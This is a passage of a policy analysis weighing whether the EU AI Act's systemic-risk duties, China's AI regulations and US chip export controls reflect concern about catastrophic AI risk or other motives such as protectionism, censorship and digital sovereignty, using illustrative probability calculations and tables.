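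The first recital also covers health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, the environment and innovation, so it can support almost any theory of why the EU passed the Act. Other recitals are more specific but not much more useful. Lawmakers wrote in the eighth that they wanted a European ecosystem of companies and public bodies creating AI, and EU leadership in trustworthy AI. This is openly an industrial ambition, but helping domestic firms grow is different from obstructing foreign ones. They wrote in the seventh that the common rules for high-risk systems should be non-discriminatory and in line with the EU's trade commitments, which is little evidence against protectionism because a protectionist government would have written the same.

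The legal basis also affects what the Act covers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model in Texas and never offers it in Europe has no duties under this provision. A similar gap in China's rules pointed towards content control, but the gap in the Act is weaker evidence of motive, because a law based on the EU's power over its internal market would naturally focus on products offered in that market.

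### Duties for models with systemic risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal focused on uses of AI in fields such as hiring and medicine. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states' governments added duties for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. They reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the Act became law in 2024.

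The strictest of these duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold in SB 53 is ten times the EU's.

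The AI Act's term "systemic risk" is broader than catastrophe. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, includes harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach. Lawmakers worried about market power could have written the provision on market impact.

The duties are closer to what a government worried about catastrophe would want. Developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from both development and use. They must also report serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, and protect their models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's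 AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks, which also appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

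| Risk named in the Code | Another motive that might explain it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ordinary fear of terrorism |
| Loss of human control over a model | None of the usual ones |
| Cyberattacks | Protecting European networks from foreign powers |
| Harmful manipulation | Consumer protection or content control |

The Code's requirement that developers assess loss of control is the best candidate for a provision that distinguishes concern about catastrophic risk from other motives. It does nothing for European cloud companies, and a government could keep legal authority over foreign technology without mentioning loss of control. But experts and officials drafted the Code after the Act had passed, so it is better evidence of what they feared than of what ministers and members of parliament feared.

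An observer looking for lawmakers' own views has to return to the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists weapons and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers, alongside the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The phrase about control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU, the United States, China and other countries endorsed at a British summit in November 2023, a month before the agreement on the Act. Lawmakers could therefore have copied it to follow other governments, without being concerned about the risk themselves.

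Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that a legislature is concerned. If a concerned legislature would include such a passage with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.1, finding the passage raises the observer's probability to 0.68. If copying makes an unconcerned legislature's probability of including it 0.25 instead, the observer's probability rises only to 0.46. However, most signatories of the declaration did not go on to introduce fines on the subject, so the binding duties are stronger evidence of concern than the copied phrase.

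### The case that the Act is protectionist

Nagrath (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act burdens American companies disproportionately. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold, 7 are American and 1 is European. American chatbots have more than 95 per cent of chatbot traffic in Europe and Chinese ones have 0.03 per cent, so Nagrath expects Chinese companies to put into research the resources that American companies put into compliance. Fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, most of which may be unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Nagrath puts its AI revenue at $13 billion, less than 5 per cent of the total.

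American officials have been blunter, though mostly about other EU laws. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules for online services and markets he considered discriminatory against American technology. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These complaints show that Washington distrusts EU technology law in general, but they are not findings about the AI Act.

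In September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urged the G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports the response of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who said that the two systems differ little in practice because Europe regulates in advance and America often does so through court cases. Her reply compares how much each side regulates but does not explain why the EU does.

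Critics of the Act can argue that strict rules cost Europe little, without showing that anybody set out to hurt American companies. Suppose the duties cost developers 10 in total, of which Europe bears only 1 because nearly all the developers are elsewhere. A European government that valued the added safety at 2 would accept the duties, while a government that valued it equally but whose own economy bore the full 10 would refuse. If the duties also helped European firms to compete, and this was worth 2 to the European government, it would accept them even if it placed no value on the safety. On this argument, even an Act passed entirely out of concern for safety would be poor evidence that the EU would sacrifice much to prevent a catastrophe.

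The EU does bear some of the burden of these duties in other ways. European businesses rely on American models and may have to wait longer for new ones, and the United States may retaliate with tariffs. But the argument still holds, because these effects add to the EU's burden without making it large.

Nagrath's case is weaker on fines. The maximum of 7 per cent of turnover that Nagrath cites applies to practices the Act bans outright. Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum for providers of general-purpose models as 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would reduce Microsoft's maximum fine from $19.7 billion to about $8.5 billion, still nearly two-thirds of the AI revenue in Nagrath's comparison. The formula can also be harsher on small companies, since €15 million is more than 3 per cent of turnover for any company that takes in less than €500 million a year.

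Few of the AI Act's duties depend on a company's nationality. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) includes a table of the duties on model providers and marks only one as specific to companies from outside Europe, the duty to appoint a representative in Europe. A foreign developer can do this without moving its servers, sharing its ownership or changing its model.

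### Which developers the threshold covers

The EU's threshold is worded neutrally, but so was Chile's alcohol tax. An observer can test the threshold in roughly the same way, by comparing each region's share of the models above it with its share of all models.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. The table's last column uses figures that Nagrath takes from Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 40 American foundation models, 14 Chinese and 3 European.

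| Developer's home | Developers above the threshold | Models above the threshold | Share of models above the threshold | Share of foundation models in the Stanford count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 26 | 79% | 70% |
| China | 3 | 4 | 12% | 25% |
| Europe | 1 | 2 | 6% | 5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 3% | Not included |

If the threshold spared European developers, Europe's share of the models above it would be well below its share of all models. The two shares are almost equal, so Europe has few models above the threshold mainly because it makes few models. The comparison is rough because it rests on only two European models and the lists cover different periods, but it shows no sign of the pattern that revealed protectionism in Chile's case.

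A threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would have suited a protectionist better. It would have excluded both European models on the list while still covering at least 11 American ones, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The European models are both from the French company Mistral, and Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10²⁵. The threshold lawmakers chose is a little below the estimate for GPT-4, the best-known frontier model in 2023, so it looks like an attempt to cover models of that class, whoever made them.

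These figures are rough because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an overestimate of that size would mean both Mistral models are below the threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it can't confidently place below the threshold. The list includes models whether or not their makers offer them in Europe, but only those on the EU market have to comply.

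A change in the criteria could make the motive clearer. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, and the European Commission (2025) has published outside studies of training compute, capabilities and reach as ways to identify risky models. A rule based on capabilities would still be closely tied to the danger. A rule based mainly on the number of users would cover American companies, which have nearly all the chatbot traffic, and might exempt Mistral. Such a rule could be defended on safety grounds, since a widely used model can do widespread harm, but it could miss a model with few users that helps one of them make a pathogen.

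### The attempt to spare foundation models

European AI companies and the governments closest to them opposed the systemic-risk duties, though they should have supported them if the duties were industrial protection under another name. In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding duties for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had both opposed strict rules for such models.

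The three governments' opposition to the duties is strong evidence against the simple version of the protectionism charge. An observer might start with a probability of 0.40 that industrial protection was the main motive for the duties. The observer might also think the governments would have opposed the duties with probability 0.1 if it was, perhaps because they had misjudged their own companies' interests, and with probability 0.5 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio of 0.2 would then lower the observer's estimate to 0.12.

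The same episode should lower the observer's estimate of how concerned those governments were. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, and they were ready to give up enforceable duties on the most capable models to help companies that trailed far behind OpenAI. The three governments may have doubted that the models were dangerous, or thought that codes of conduct would be enough. Parliament had pressed hardest for binding rules. An observer who credits "the EU" with concern about catastrophe is therefore describing the side that won the argument, a problem Shepsle raised about legislatures.

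The three governments won a compromise in December 2023. The agreement kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for models above the threshold, and it gave codes of practice a role in compliance. No European developer was then known to have a model above the threshold, so the compromise initially spared European companies the strictest duties, which gives the critics some support.

Mistral Large, released in February 2024, appears to have exceeded the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training. Parliament and the governments left the threshold unchanged when they gave the Act their final approval in March and May. The Commission has had the power to amend it since the Act became law, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. The EU therefore could have raised the threshold to benefit a domestic company, but didn't. It may not have known how much computing power Mistral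 had used, since even Epoch AI has to estimate it from the cost of training.

Mistral later signed the Code of Practice, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Soares reports that Meta refused and that Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. This partial signature is weak evidence against the charge of protectionism, because it suggests that one American developer found the safety duties easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency. Signing a voluntary code shows what a company will accept, which may be quite different from what it would have chosen.

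### What the EU postponed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to make compliance easier. Lawmakers had to choose which duties to delay, so the Omnibus is evidence of their priorities.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
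| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change |

The Omnibus amends Article 50, on transparency, and Article 56, on codes of practice, but leaves Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk duties, unchanged. The change to Article 56 removes the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, but companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted before the Omnibus passed that the delay would not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose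 models. The new fining powers took effect six days after the Omnibus entered into force.

The EU delayed the high-risk duties, which mostly protect job applicants, patients and borrowers, and kept the systemic-risk duties, which cover weapons and loss of control. That choice fits concern about catastrophe, but a legislature that cared equally about both sets of duties would have made it too, because nobody was ready to apply the high-risk ones. The EU's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for those duties were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce them. The systemic-risk duties depended on neither, since companies had the Code of Practice and the Commission enforces these duties itself.

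Missing standards explain only part of the Omnibus. Lawmakers also weakened companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, although that duty needed no standards, and moved machinery out of the main regime into its own product law. They cited compliance burdens or overlapping rules in both cases. So they were willing to lighten duties to reduce the burden on companies, but they left the systemic-risk duties unchanged. If a concerned EU would have done this with probability 0.9 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and the probability that the EU is concerned rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

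A protectionist EU might have made the same choices. Europe has many manufacturers of machines and medical devices but only one developer known to be near the AI frontier, so postponing the high-risk duties helps European industry while the systemic-risk duties still fall mostly on American companies. Nagrath, however, maintains that American companies also build most of the high-risk systems used in Europe. If so, the delay helped them too, which counts against the protectionist reading. If she is wrong, that reading fits the Omnibus better, but the Act as a whole burdens American companies less than she claims.

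By July 2026 Washington had spent a year threatening the EU over its digital rules. This gave the EU a reason to offer concessions on model regulation, but it kept the duties. Concern about catastrophe could explain that decision. So could the wish to show that no foreign government writes European law, which is close to the definition of digital sovereignty. The threats made the duties riskier to keep but also more valuable as a symbol of independence, and an observer can't easily tell which mattered more.

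Spending on enforcement is less ambiguous evidence because the EU has to keep paying for it. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff under the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If governments approve the posts and the office hires people who can test models for dangerous capabilities, that will be better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than leaving the Act's articles unchanged for another year. If the money goes mainly to lawyers for copyright disputes, observers should not infer such concern from it.

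The first use of the new powers was mixed in this respect. On 1 September 2026 the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, and a spokesman told reporters that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to Stan. Epoch AI's list has only 12 developers, so the requests also went to companies other than the makers of the most capable models. The first fines will be easier to interpret, especially if the AI Office finds similar failings at Mistral and at an American company.

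### A separate package for sovereignty

The EU openly wants to depend less on foreign technology. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for digital sovereignty, and her second Commission includes a vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy". Burwell and Propp note that the term still has no clear definition. Europeans disagree about whether sovereignty means favouring European companies, and whether it should cover every sector or only some.

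The Commission has also planned laws for this purpose. Mondaq, a legal and business analysis site, described the Commission's tech sovereignty package shortly before the planned launch in May 2026. A Cloud and AI Development Act would aim to triple Europe's "sovereign" cloud capacity within seven years and might direct public bodies to buy European cloud services. A second law would let the Commission invest directly in chip factories. Three American companies control more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, so a preference for European suppliers would shift far more business to European companies than the systemic-risk duties could.

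A state that can pursue sovereignty directly has less need to hide that aim in a safety law. Suppose a concerned EU would adopt the systemic-risk duties with probability 0.6. An unconcerned EU that wanted more sovereignty might adopt them with probability 0.3 if it had no better instrument, but only 0.1 if it could pass a "Buy European" law. Adoption would then raise an observer's belief that the EU is concerned from 0.30 to 0.46 in the first case (a likelihood ratio of 2) and to 0.72 in the second (a likelihood ratio of 6).

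The EU agreed the duties in 2023 and planned the sovereignty package for 2026, so the smaller increase is the better guide to the original decision. The larger increase would apply to a decision to keep the duties once the package was in force. Even then, a "Buy European" procurement law would affect what governments buy, while the AI Act affects what anyone in Europe can use. A protectionist would therefore still want something for the private market, where trade rules make open discrimination harder.

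The policies are also less separate in practice. Virkkunen is both vice-president for tech sovereignty and responsible for the AI Act, so the choice of agency fits both motives. According to Mondaq, the EU sees its digital rules partly as leverage in case trade negotiations fail. A rule introduced for safety can later become a bargaining chip, and its enforcement will then depend on how trade talks are going.

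The content of the systemic-risk duties is the best reason not to overstate sovereignty as a motive. The duties include no requirements about server location, owners' nationality or the origin of components, so Google can comply fully without making Europe any less dependent on it.

Sovereignty in the sense of legal authority is harder to separate from safety. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that some members of the European Parliament doubted von der Leyen's promise to shape AI development, because most leading developers are outside Europe. A European government that feared a catastrophe would face the same difficulty, and would have to rely mainly on its power over foreign companies that want to sell in its market. It would need authority over American models to help prevent a catastrophe, so evidence that the EU wants this authority need not count against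 its concern about catastrophic risk.

### How Europeans read American chip controls

Europeans face a similar problem with American rules. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China, and the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* finds it unclear whether the controls mostly serve national security, government revenue or industrial policy. They affect Europe directly, as when Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, against the wishes of ASML, the Dutch company that makes them.

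Some features of the US chip export controls suggest a security motive. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration restricted sales to China even though American chip companies lost customers, which a government interested only in its own industry would have been reluctant to do. It is harder to explain in this way why the second Trump administration agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia sell a restricted chip in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. If the chip was dangerous in Chinese hands, the payment did not make it safer. Officials may have decided that this chip was too weak to matter, in which case the payment shows an interest in revenue but is poor evidence of how they view stronger chips.

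The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers with different access to AI chips and put some EU members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, under stricter licensing than others. The official reason was the risk of smuggling to countries such as China and Russia. But goods move freely within the EU, so a chip sold to a favoured member could cross a border without a check, and European leaders feared that the rule would break up their single market. The rule's poor fit with its stated purpose could mean that smuggling was a pretext, but it could equally mean that officials in Washington had considered each country separately and paid little attention to how the EU works.

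The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, saying the rule had stifled American innovation. According to the Atlantic Council, it has since treated allies largely as export destinations. Its officials also seem to disagree about China, so a European government that asks what "Washington" wants from export controls may be looking for a single motive that doesn't exist. An American who asks what "Brussels" wanted from the AI Act has a similar problem, because Parliament and the three governments that opposed the Act's strictest duties wanted different things.

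European leaders worry that the United States could change any of these controls in a deal with China. Such a deal would give them better evidence of American motives. If Washington gave up its limits on the most capable chips in exchange for Chinese purchases of American goods, they would learn that it valued the sales more than the protection. If it kept the limits and made concessions on tariffs instead, the security explanation would be much better supported.

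## Whether motives that cannot be separated destroy the signal

Most AI rules in China, the European Union and the United States have several plausible motives, and foreign observers often can't tell which of them mattered. This makes some rules useless as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, but fewer than it first appears. There is also a case for focusing less on motive and more on what a government can do and has lasting reasons to do.

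### When the signal fails completely

A rule provides no information about concern if concerned and unconcerned states would have acted identically. Another motive makes a rule uninformative in this way if it is certain to be present, is enough to produce the whole rule, and leaves nothing for concern to add. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because concern can affect a rule's clauses, strictness, timing and enforcement, all of which an observer can examine.

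Suppose a state's censors want a testing rule with a strictness of 6 on a ten-point scale, and the state adopts the highest level that any of its motives requires.

| Level of concern | Observer's starting probability | Strictness that concern alone calls for | Strictness the state adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 6 |
| Mild | 0.20 | 4 | 6 |
| Strong | 0.10 | 8 | 8 |

An observer who sees a strictness of 6 can't tell mild concern from none, so the sceptic is partly right. But the observer can rule out strong concern, which lowers the probability of any concern from 0.30 to 0.22 (0.20/0.90). A strictness of 8 would have shown that the state was strongly concerned. The signal fails completely only if the censors want rules at least as strict as the most worried government would. If they wanted a strictness of 9, all three kinds of state would adopt 9, and the observer's estimate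 would stay at 0.30. Observers can therefore infer less about a government's concern when it has other reasons to regulate heavily than when those reasons call for only light regulation.

The example assumes that the motives overlap instead of each adding requirements to the rule. If each ministry insisted on its own extra tests, even mild concern about catastrophic risk would make the rule a little stricter, but an observer would struggle to tell whether that concern or an unusually keen censor was responsible. An observer can infer almost nothing about such concern from China's Interim Measures for generative AI, because content control and consumer protection explain nearly everything in them.

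### What a state adds to a mixed rule

A diagnostic provision added to a mixed law, such as a pathogen test in a testing regime built for censorship, can still be evidence of concern.

Additions to an existing testing regime are weaker evidence of concern than a new regime because they cost less. Setting up a regime might cost a state 10 units, but once officials test every chatbot for forbidden opinions, adding questions about weapons might cost only 1. A government with a slight interest in the subject, or a wish to look responsible, would pay that. Suppose a concerned state with such a regime would add the questions with probability 0.9 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.3. An observer who initially puts the probability of concern at 0.35 should raise it to 0.62 if the questions are there and lower it to 0.07 if they are missing.

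Including a measure that is easy to add is therefore modest evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, while omitting it can be strong evidence against such concern. China's 2025 testing standard requires no questions about weapons, which by this reasoning suggests a lack of concern, though China might run such tests elsewhere or in secret.

Observers can also learn about concern from changes in one country's laws over time. In the earlier calculation, concern accounted for only 0.20 of a law's unexpected strictness because the other motive varied twice as much across governments. Within one country, that motive may hardly vary from year to year. If changes in concern have a standard deviation of 1 and changes in the other motive have a standard deviation of 0.5, concern accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80, of an unexpected change in strictness.

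China's content control has been fairly steady. The 2023 rules required chatbots to uphold socialist values, and *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (etnet, 2026) reports that draft data rules from November 2026 would still forbid AI companies to generate content that conflicts with "mainstream" values. Meanwhile, official attention to other dangers has grown. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Matt Sheehan said that from 2021 to mid-2023 the Chinese government treated AI regulation as a way to manage public opinion. In 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public safety. According to Sheehan, this was the first direct reference to AI safety in such a high-level document, and later official explanations tended to group the subject with large industrial accidents. The weapons and loss-of-control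 passages in Framework 2.0 followed in 2025.

On 3 November 2026 an official of China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced work on laws and safety standards covering AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* cites Bloomberg's view that the plans reflect recognition that AI could escape control or help with cyberattacks.

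This sequence is better evidence of concern than any one of the texts, but concern and content control were not the only motives. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI risks and incidents, so China had more reason to impress foreigners by November than in 2023. If changes in that motive also have a standard deviation of 1, concern's share of an unexpected change drops from 0.80 to 0.44. A change is also evidence only that concern has risen, possibly from almost nothing.

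### Can tools built for censorship serve frontier safety?

An observer who can't tell why a state built a regulatory system can still assess what the system could be used for. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes China's algorithm registry, a database of how companies train and use their algorithms, as a reusable tool, like scaffolding, that makes each new regulation easier to build. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, applies the idea to frontier models, suggesting that a government able to decide which models go online could later use this power against frontier risks.

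China has reused the registry at least twice, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls it a cornerstone of Chinese AI regulation.

| Rules | In force from | Use of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies file within ten working days of launching a service |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | January 2023 | Almost the same filing |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | The same filing on paper, but in practice officials also test public models before launch |

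The third use is the best evidence for the capacity argument. Companies now give provincial officials test accounts, and may have to retrain a model several times before the regulator is satisfied. Officials turned a form that companies filed after launch into something close to a licence, with little change to the written rules. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice came first and formal law might follow. Angela Zhang, who sees Chinese regulation as lenient, reports that many companies only have to register. Judging by Bit Wise's interviews, this is true of the older filing, but the newer process for public chatbots is much harder. By August 2024, 190 models had passed it.

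A rival's capacity to carry out an agreement can matter more to a foreign government than a small change in its estimate of the rival's concern. Suppose the government puts the probability that the rival wants to carry out a testing agreement at 0.35, and the probability that it could if it wanted to at 0.4. The probability that the rival both wants to and can is then 0.14. If a working registry raises the second figure to 0.8, the combined probability doubles to 0.28, although the government has learned nothing about the rival's motive.

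However, capacity built for one purpose may not transfer to another. All three sets of rules require services to file if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. China has therefore shown that it can reuse a regulatory tool for new kinds of content, but not that it can use one for a different kind of danger.

The tests are the part least likely to transfer. Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the security self-assessment companies had to upload might cover misuse and attacks on models as well as public expression, but its contents were secret. By 2024 every insider Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security came first, and the standard that followed confirmed it. Sheehan told Colville that worries about the most powerful models were "pretty different" from compliance with the generative AI rules. Newer tests may not fill the gap either. Chen (2026), in *China works on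 AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that Chinese authorities were building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are problems for businesses and consumers.

The CAC may also lack the necessary staff and legal scope. Sheehan expected its leading role to weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and before ChatGPT it was the science ministry that had written about loss of human control. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thoroughly checking only high-risk models. That would help frontier safety only if "high-risk" came to mean dangerous capabilities rather than political influence. The registry also misses models that nobody offers to the public. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted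 305 models, about 45 per cent of which were registered. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to release them.

The power to hold back a launch, a list of who builds models, and companies' habit of giving officials access would all carry over. These are worth having, and many governments lack them. But a state with that much control over its laboratories could also find it easier to hide a breach of an agreement.

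### Would a selfish reason last longer?

A government planning its own restraint needs to know whether its rival will keep an agreement, and a selfish reason for keeping it may last longer than a sincere one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "type shift" problem. Models of signalling usually assume that a state's preferences stay the same, but officials leave office, and those who remain may change their minds as their power grows. A belief in catastrophic risk can disappear with the people who held it, whereas the Chinese Communist Party's wish to control everything in China has survived many changes of leader.

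Suppose a sincere reason survives each change of leadership with probability 0.6 and a selfish one with probability 0.9. After two changes, the sincere reason survives with probability 0.36 and the selfish one with probability 0.81. An observer would therefore be wrong to dismiss the selfish government as a poor partner, provided its interest requires the same actions as the agreement.

That proviso is the weak point of the argument. The table lists what a government acting on a single motive would probably want from four possible terms of an agreement. The entries are judgements, and real governments have several motives at once.

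| Motive | Pre-release testing | Limits on open weights | Reporting of internal development | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk concern | For, if the tests cover dangerous capabilities | For, above some level of danger | For | For, if rivals accept them too |
| Content control | For, if the tests cover forbidden content | For at home, where users could remove filters | Mostly indifferent, since the models have no audience | Indifferent |
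| Consumer protection | For, if the tests cover harm to users | Weakly for, since nobody may answer for a modified model | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Digital sovereignty | For, if its own officials run the tests | Against, if free foreign models reduce its dependence | For reports to itself, against sharing them abroad | Against, if it is trying to replace foreign models |
| Industrial protection | For, if foreign companies bear the burden | Against, if openness wins its companies customers | Against, to protect trade secrets | Against, unless its companies are behind |

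Any of these motives can lead a government to support pre-release testing, so a foreign government can expect a rival to accept a testing requirement without knowing the rival's motive. But governments with different motives would test for different things. A censoring state could sign a testing agreement, check every chatbot for forbidden opinions, and claim that it had complied. To prevent this, the agreement would have to specify which dangerous capabilities each side must test for, and a purely selfish government would then lose interest.

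Limits on open weights (trained models that anyone can download and modify) would be harder to obtain from China. Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing theirs, and at the November 2026 briefing the government promised to keep encouraging open AI development until 2030. Censors might want to restrict such models at home, but Chinese industry benefits from releasing them. The government would probably accept limits only if it were strongly concerned about misuse or if Chinese companies changed their business model.

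Motive matters most in the last two columns. Fear of catastrophe is the only motive in the table that gives a government a dependable reason to limit training or share reports on unreleased models. A country whose companies are behind might support limits on training to help them catch up, but it would lose that reason once they did. These two terms would also do the most to slow a dangerous race, so the terms that selfish motives can dependably support are mainly those a foreign government needs least.

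When interests coincide, an agreement shows little about what either side believes. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither leader is likely to want a machine to take command of his forces, whatever he thinks about the risk of catastrophe. Each therefore has a lasting reason to keep the promise, although neither can easily check that the other is keeping it.

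Selfish reasons are also a disadvantage when an agreement on AI has gaps, as any will, since nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. A government that fears a catastrophe has a reason to apply the agreement to a danger its drafters missed, while one that complied because it wanted a registry of chatbots does not.

### Designing rules that foreigners can believe

A state that wants others to believe in its concern about catastrophic risk can make that concern easier to infer by writing rules that its other motives would not produce. For example, it can address catastrophic risk in a separate law, as California did in SB 53. Passing a separate law takes far more political effort than adding a clause to a larger one. But if safety advocates need the votes of legislators who want censorship, a mixed law may be the only one they can pass, so bundling is weak evidence that they were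 insincere.

A Chinese proposal from October 2026 shows that tying duties to a model's capabilities and imposing them on domestic companies first is not enough evidence of concern over catastrophic risk. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that crosses any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. California also uses the first threshold. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, but four had passed the second.

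A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The spokesperson mentioned technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself. The Indian Express' opinion article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the proposal is a means of leverage. It notes that the list includes chip design and methods of combining different makers' chips, which carry no risk of misuse. Foreigners could still use Chinese models as a service, which would keep them dependent on Chinese providers. The full list of 40 technologies also contains 12 solar and 5 biomedical ones, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

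The argument about services is the weaker part of the case, because a provider can monitor a service and cut off a dangerous user but can't recall weights that someone has downloaded. The thresholds are stronger evidence, because a model can enter the top ten through usage or training efficiency, neither of which makes it dangerous, and some models will be in the top ten however safe they all are. Exports for open-source development would also get licences automatically, though a government afraid of misuse should worry most about powerful models that anyone can download. The malicious-code controls may reflect real fear of cyberattacks, but industrial protection and leverage explain the proposal as a whole better. It would also restrict Chinese companies only in their dealings with foreigners, leaving them free to build any model at home.

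The remaining method is for a state to make sacrifices that bring no domestic benefit. Patell and Guest examine such signals as a way for the United States, if AI gave it overwhelming power, to convince adversaries that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. A state could show this restraint without worrying about AI accidents at all. But a state that does worry about them faces a similar difficulty, because a state that is only pretending to worry also wants others to believe it.

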